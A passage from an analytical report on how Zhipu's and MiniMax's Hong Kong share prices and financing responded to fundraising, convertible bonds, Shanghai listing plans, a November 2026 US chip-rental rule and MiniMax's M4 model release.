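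When a company's share price is high, it can raise this money by issuing far fewer new shares, so existing shareholders keep more of the company. At Zhipu's price on 13 July, raising HK$31.4 billion would have required new shares equal to about 4% of the company, compared with 61% at its offer price. If MiniMax had raised the full HK$16 billion by selling shares at its price that day, the new shares would have equalled 23% of the company, compared with less than 4% at its peak in March. Investors' enthusiasm therefore reduced the damage from expensive computing, because Zhipu could pay for more of it without issuing many new shares.

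HK$31.4 billion would cover more than eight years of Zhipu's computing at the rate it spent in the first half of 2026. Zhipu planned to grow much faster than that rate would allow, but money was no longer its most obvious constraint. It could still be short of chips, because some of those it wanted were not for sale to it.

The later fall in the share price made some of this financing riskier. Z.AI's *股份发行人证券变动的月报表2026年11月* (2026), Zhipu's monthly return to the Hong Kong exchange, lists RMB20.1 billion (about $3 billion) of convertible bonds due in 2027. They pay no interest, but holders can exchange them for shares at HK$892.50 each. At the 24 November price of HK$329.40, holders would do better to take repayment. The price would have to rise by 171% before conversion became worthwhile. If it doesn't, Zhipu will have to repay or refinance a sum equal to more than six years of its computing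 costs at the first-half rate.

The return also shows that Zhipu had 487.6 million shares by the end of November, 41.6 million more than in early July. At HK$1,645 a share, the July sale would have accounted for only about half of that increase, so Zhipu probably issued more shares later, at lower prices.

### Plans to list in Shanghai

Both companies also want to sell shares in mainland China. MiniMax signed a listing guidance agreement on 29 May, China Daily reported, and Zhipu had already begun preparing to list on Shanghai's STAR Market, a board for technology companies. Zhipu still aimed to list in Shanghai in late June, according to The Business Times' *Zhipu said to weigh multibillion-dollar share sale in Hong Kong* (2026).

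A mainland listing would help Zhipu more with the effects of US policy. Zhipu had to exclude US investors from its Hong Kong offer, but US rules on investment in Chinese AI don't restrict Chinese savers. Gordon (2026), in *Moonshot, DeepSeek, and the Great Chinese AI IPO Rush*, notes that mainland exchanges give companies access to many small domestic investors but less international money. He also finds that companies working to replace technology restricted by US controls tend to list on the mainland first, as the chip designer Moore Threads did.

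The two companies may have to compete harder for investors by then. According to Gordon, DeepSeek was aiming for a Shanghai listing as early as the second quarter of 2027, and Moonshot was reportedly preparing one in Hong Kong. Scarcity had been one reason to buy Zhipu and MiniMax in January, and these listings would reduce it.

The Shanghai plans have added little to what investors know about export controls. A guidance agreement, in which a company hires a securities firm to prepare it for a listing, comes before the prospectus and contains no risk factors. A Shanghai prospectus would be more useful, especially from Zhipu, because its directors would have to decide what to say about the Entity List now that the condition behind their December 2025 assurance has failed.

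### The November rule

The US rule on renting chips abroad is the clearest example of a restriction that takes away computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security dated its announcement Sunday 15 November. By 9.50 the next morning in Hong Kong, MiniMax's shares were down more than 13% and Zhipu's more than 10%. MiniMax had lost 20.5% by Wednesday's close. On Friday 20 November, the day after the rule took effect, MiniMax fell again by more than 10% and Zhipu by more than 9% in early trading.

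The rule could also have helped Zhipu a little, because its rival Moonshot depends more than Zhipu does on chips rented abroad. If investors were responding to the rule, they evidently thought the loss of chips mattered more than any harm to Moonshot. MiniMax's shares fell further, which is consistent with its greater dependence on servers outside China.

However, it isn't certain that the rule caused the falls. Sunday in Washington lasts until 1 p.m. on Monday in Hong Kong, so the announcement may have come after the shares dropped. They had fallen sharply on Friday 13 November, before the rule came out. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the day before, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). Huang had personal ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company that Nvidia supplies. Morrison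 Foerster described the rule as coming amid worldwide attention to chips being diverted to China. Some investors may therefore have expected tighter controls and sold early, in which case Monday's fall understates the effect.

From Monday to Wednesday, mainland investors bought HK$596 million more of MiniMax's shares than they sold, through the trading link between the mainland and Hong Kong. They may have thought the rule would do less harm than the sellers feared, or that the shares had become cheap.

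The reported delay to Zhipu's GLM-5.5 is even harder to connect to a price change, because it became public when the shares were moving by 10% or more on many days. Zhipu also released GLM-5.4 on 23 November, which may have offset some of the disappointment.

### MiniMax's rebound in December

MiniMax's shares doubled between 25 November and 7 December, although the US rule stayed in force. Most reports attributed the rise to M4, a 2.74-trillion-parameter model that MiniMax released on 3 December. Caixin's *MiniMax 2.74万亿大参数模型终发布 股价一度大涨48%* (2026) linked the interest in M4 to worries that Chinese developers were short of computing power.

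M4 addresses part of that problem. MiniMax adapted it to run on Huawei and Alibaba chips, and founder Yan Junjie said a shortage of high-bandwidth memory in China had shaped the design. The system stores most of its record of the text on ordinary solid-state drives and uses high-bandwidth memory only for the parts it needs most often. In a test by the research firm SemiAnalysis, each Huawei chip running M4 produced about three times as much text as an Nvidia GB300 running Kimi K3.1. The Huawei chip has only 13% of the GB300's computing power, so the result mainly reflects differences between the two models.

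But National Business Daily's *股价大涨超40%！MiniMax，重磅发布* (2026) points out that MiniMax did not train M4 on Chinese chips. The November rule is a bigger threat to training. MiniMax would need about 15 months to train another model with M4's 66 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens using 750 H100s, roughly the most that a foreign data centre may provide without a licence. The rebound is therefore better evidence of confidence in MiniMax's current products than in its ability to keep building larger models.

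MiniMax joined the Hang Seng China Enterprises Index on 7 December, so funds that track the index had another reason to buy that day: they needed to hold its shares.

### Correcting for the market

Analysts usually estimate how much news affected a company's share price by subtracting the change in similar companies' share prices from the change in its own. TMTPost's *AI大模型等港股热门概念股跌幅扩大，智谱跌超11%* gives share price changes for the afternoon of 13 November, the last trading day before the rule. It includes two hardware companies, the circuit board materials maker Kingboard Laminates and the chipmaker Hua Hong.

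- **Hardware shares:** (−9.7% − 6.7%) ÷ 2 = −8.2%
- **Zhipu:** −11.3% − (−8.2%) = −3.1 percentage points
- **MiniMax:** −8.3% − (−8.2%) = −0.1 percentage points

The 8.2% fall in hardware shares was almost three-quarters as large as Zhipu's fall and nearly as large as MiniMax's. If hardware shares fell by the same amount on Monday, the rule might explain only about 5 percentage points of MiniMax's drop that morning and 2 of Zhipu's.

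The estimated effect on Zhipu and MiniMax depends heavily on which shares they are compared with. Young, volatile shares often move more than the market. If Zhipu and MiniMax normally move 1.5 times as much as hardware shares, they should have fallen 12.3% on 13 November, and both did better than that. Chipmakers' shares might also stay steady on news of tighter export controls while developers' shares fall, in which case a comparison with chipmakers would overstate the harm to developers.

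Even a careful correction would leave a lot of noise. MiniMax's shares were up or down by at least 7% at some point on six of the 11 trading days from 13 to 27 November. For a share this volatile, a 10% fall after a US announcement is not unusual enough to show that the announcement caused it.

Reported price changes also depend on the time of day, and a headline about a "jump" may describe a price that lasted only minutes. On 24 November Zhipu's shares went from a gain of 15% to a loss of 3% in one morning, amid news that Nvidia was rehiring Huang and that a Hong Kong technology index would expand. On 4 December MiniMax was up 48% at one point, according to National Business Daily's *港股MiniMax飙升48%，智谱上涨20%* (2026), but only 27% by lunchtime. Zhipu rose about 20% that morning and then briefly fell below the previous day's close.

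Such swings are larger when few shares are available to trade. About 46% of Zhipu's shares were still unlisted at the end of November, and most of the listed shares probably belonged to earlier shareholders who could not yet sell.

### What the returns reveal about January's buyers

By 24 November, Zhipu's shares were worth nearly three times their offer price and 150% more than their first-day close. By 7 December, MiniMax's shares were 6% above their offer price but 49% below their first-day close.

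These returns don't show that Zhipu's buyers had assessed the sanctions correctly, because a buyer who knew nothing about the Entity List would have made the same profit. Demand grew so fast that Zhipu could pay more for computing, turn away subscribers and still grow far faster than the roughly 71% a year that a first-day buyer needed.

The price investors paid mattered much more. An investor who bought Zhipu shares at their June peak had lost 89% by 24 November, although the company had been on the Entity List the whole time.
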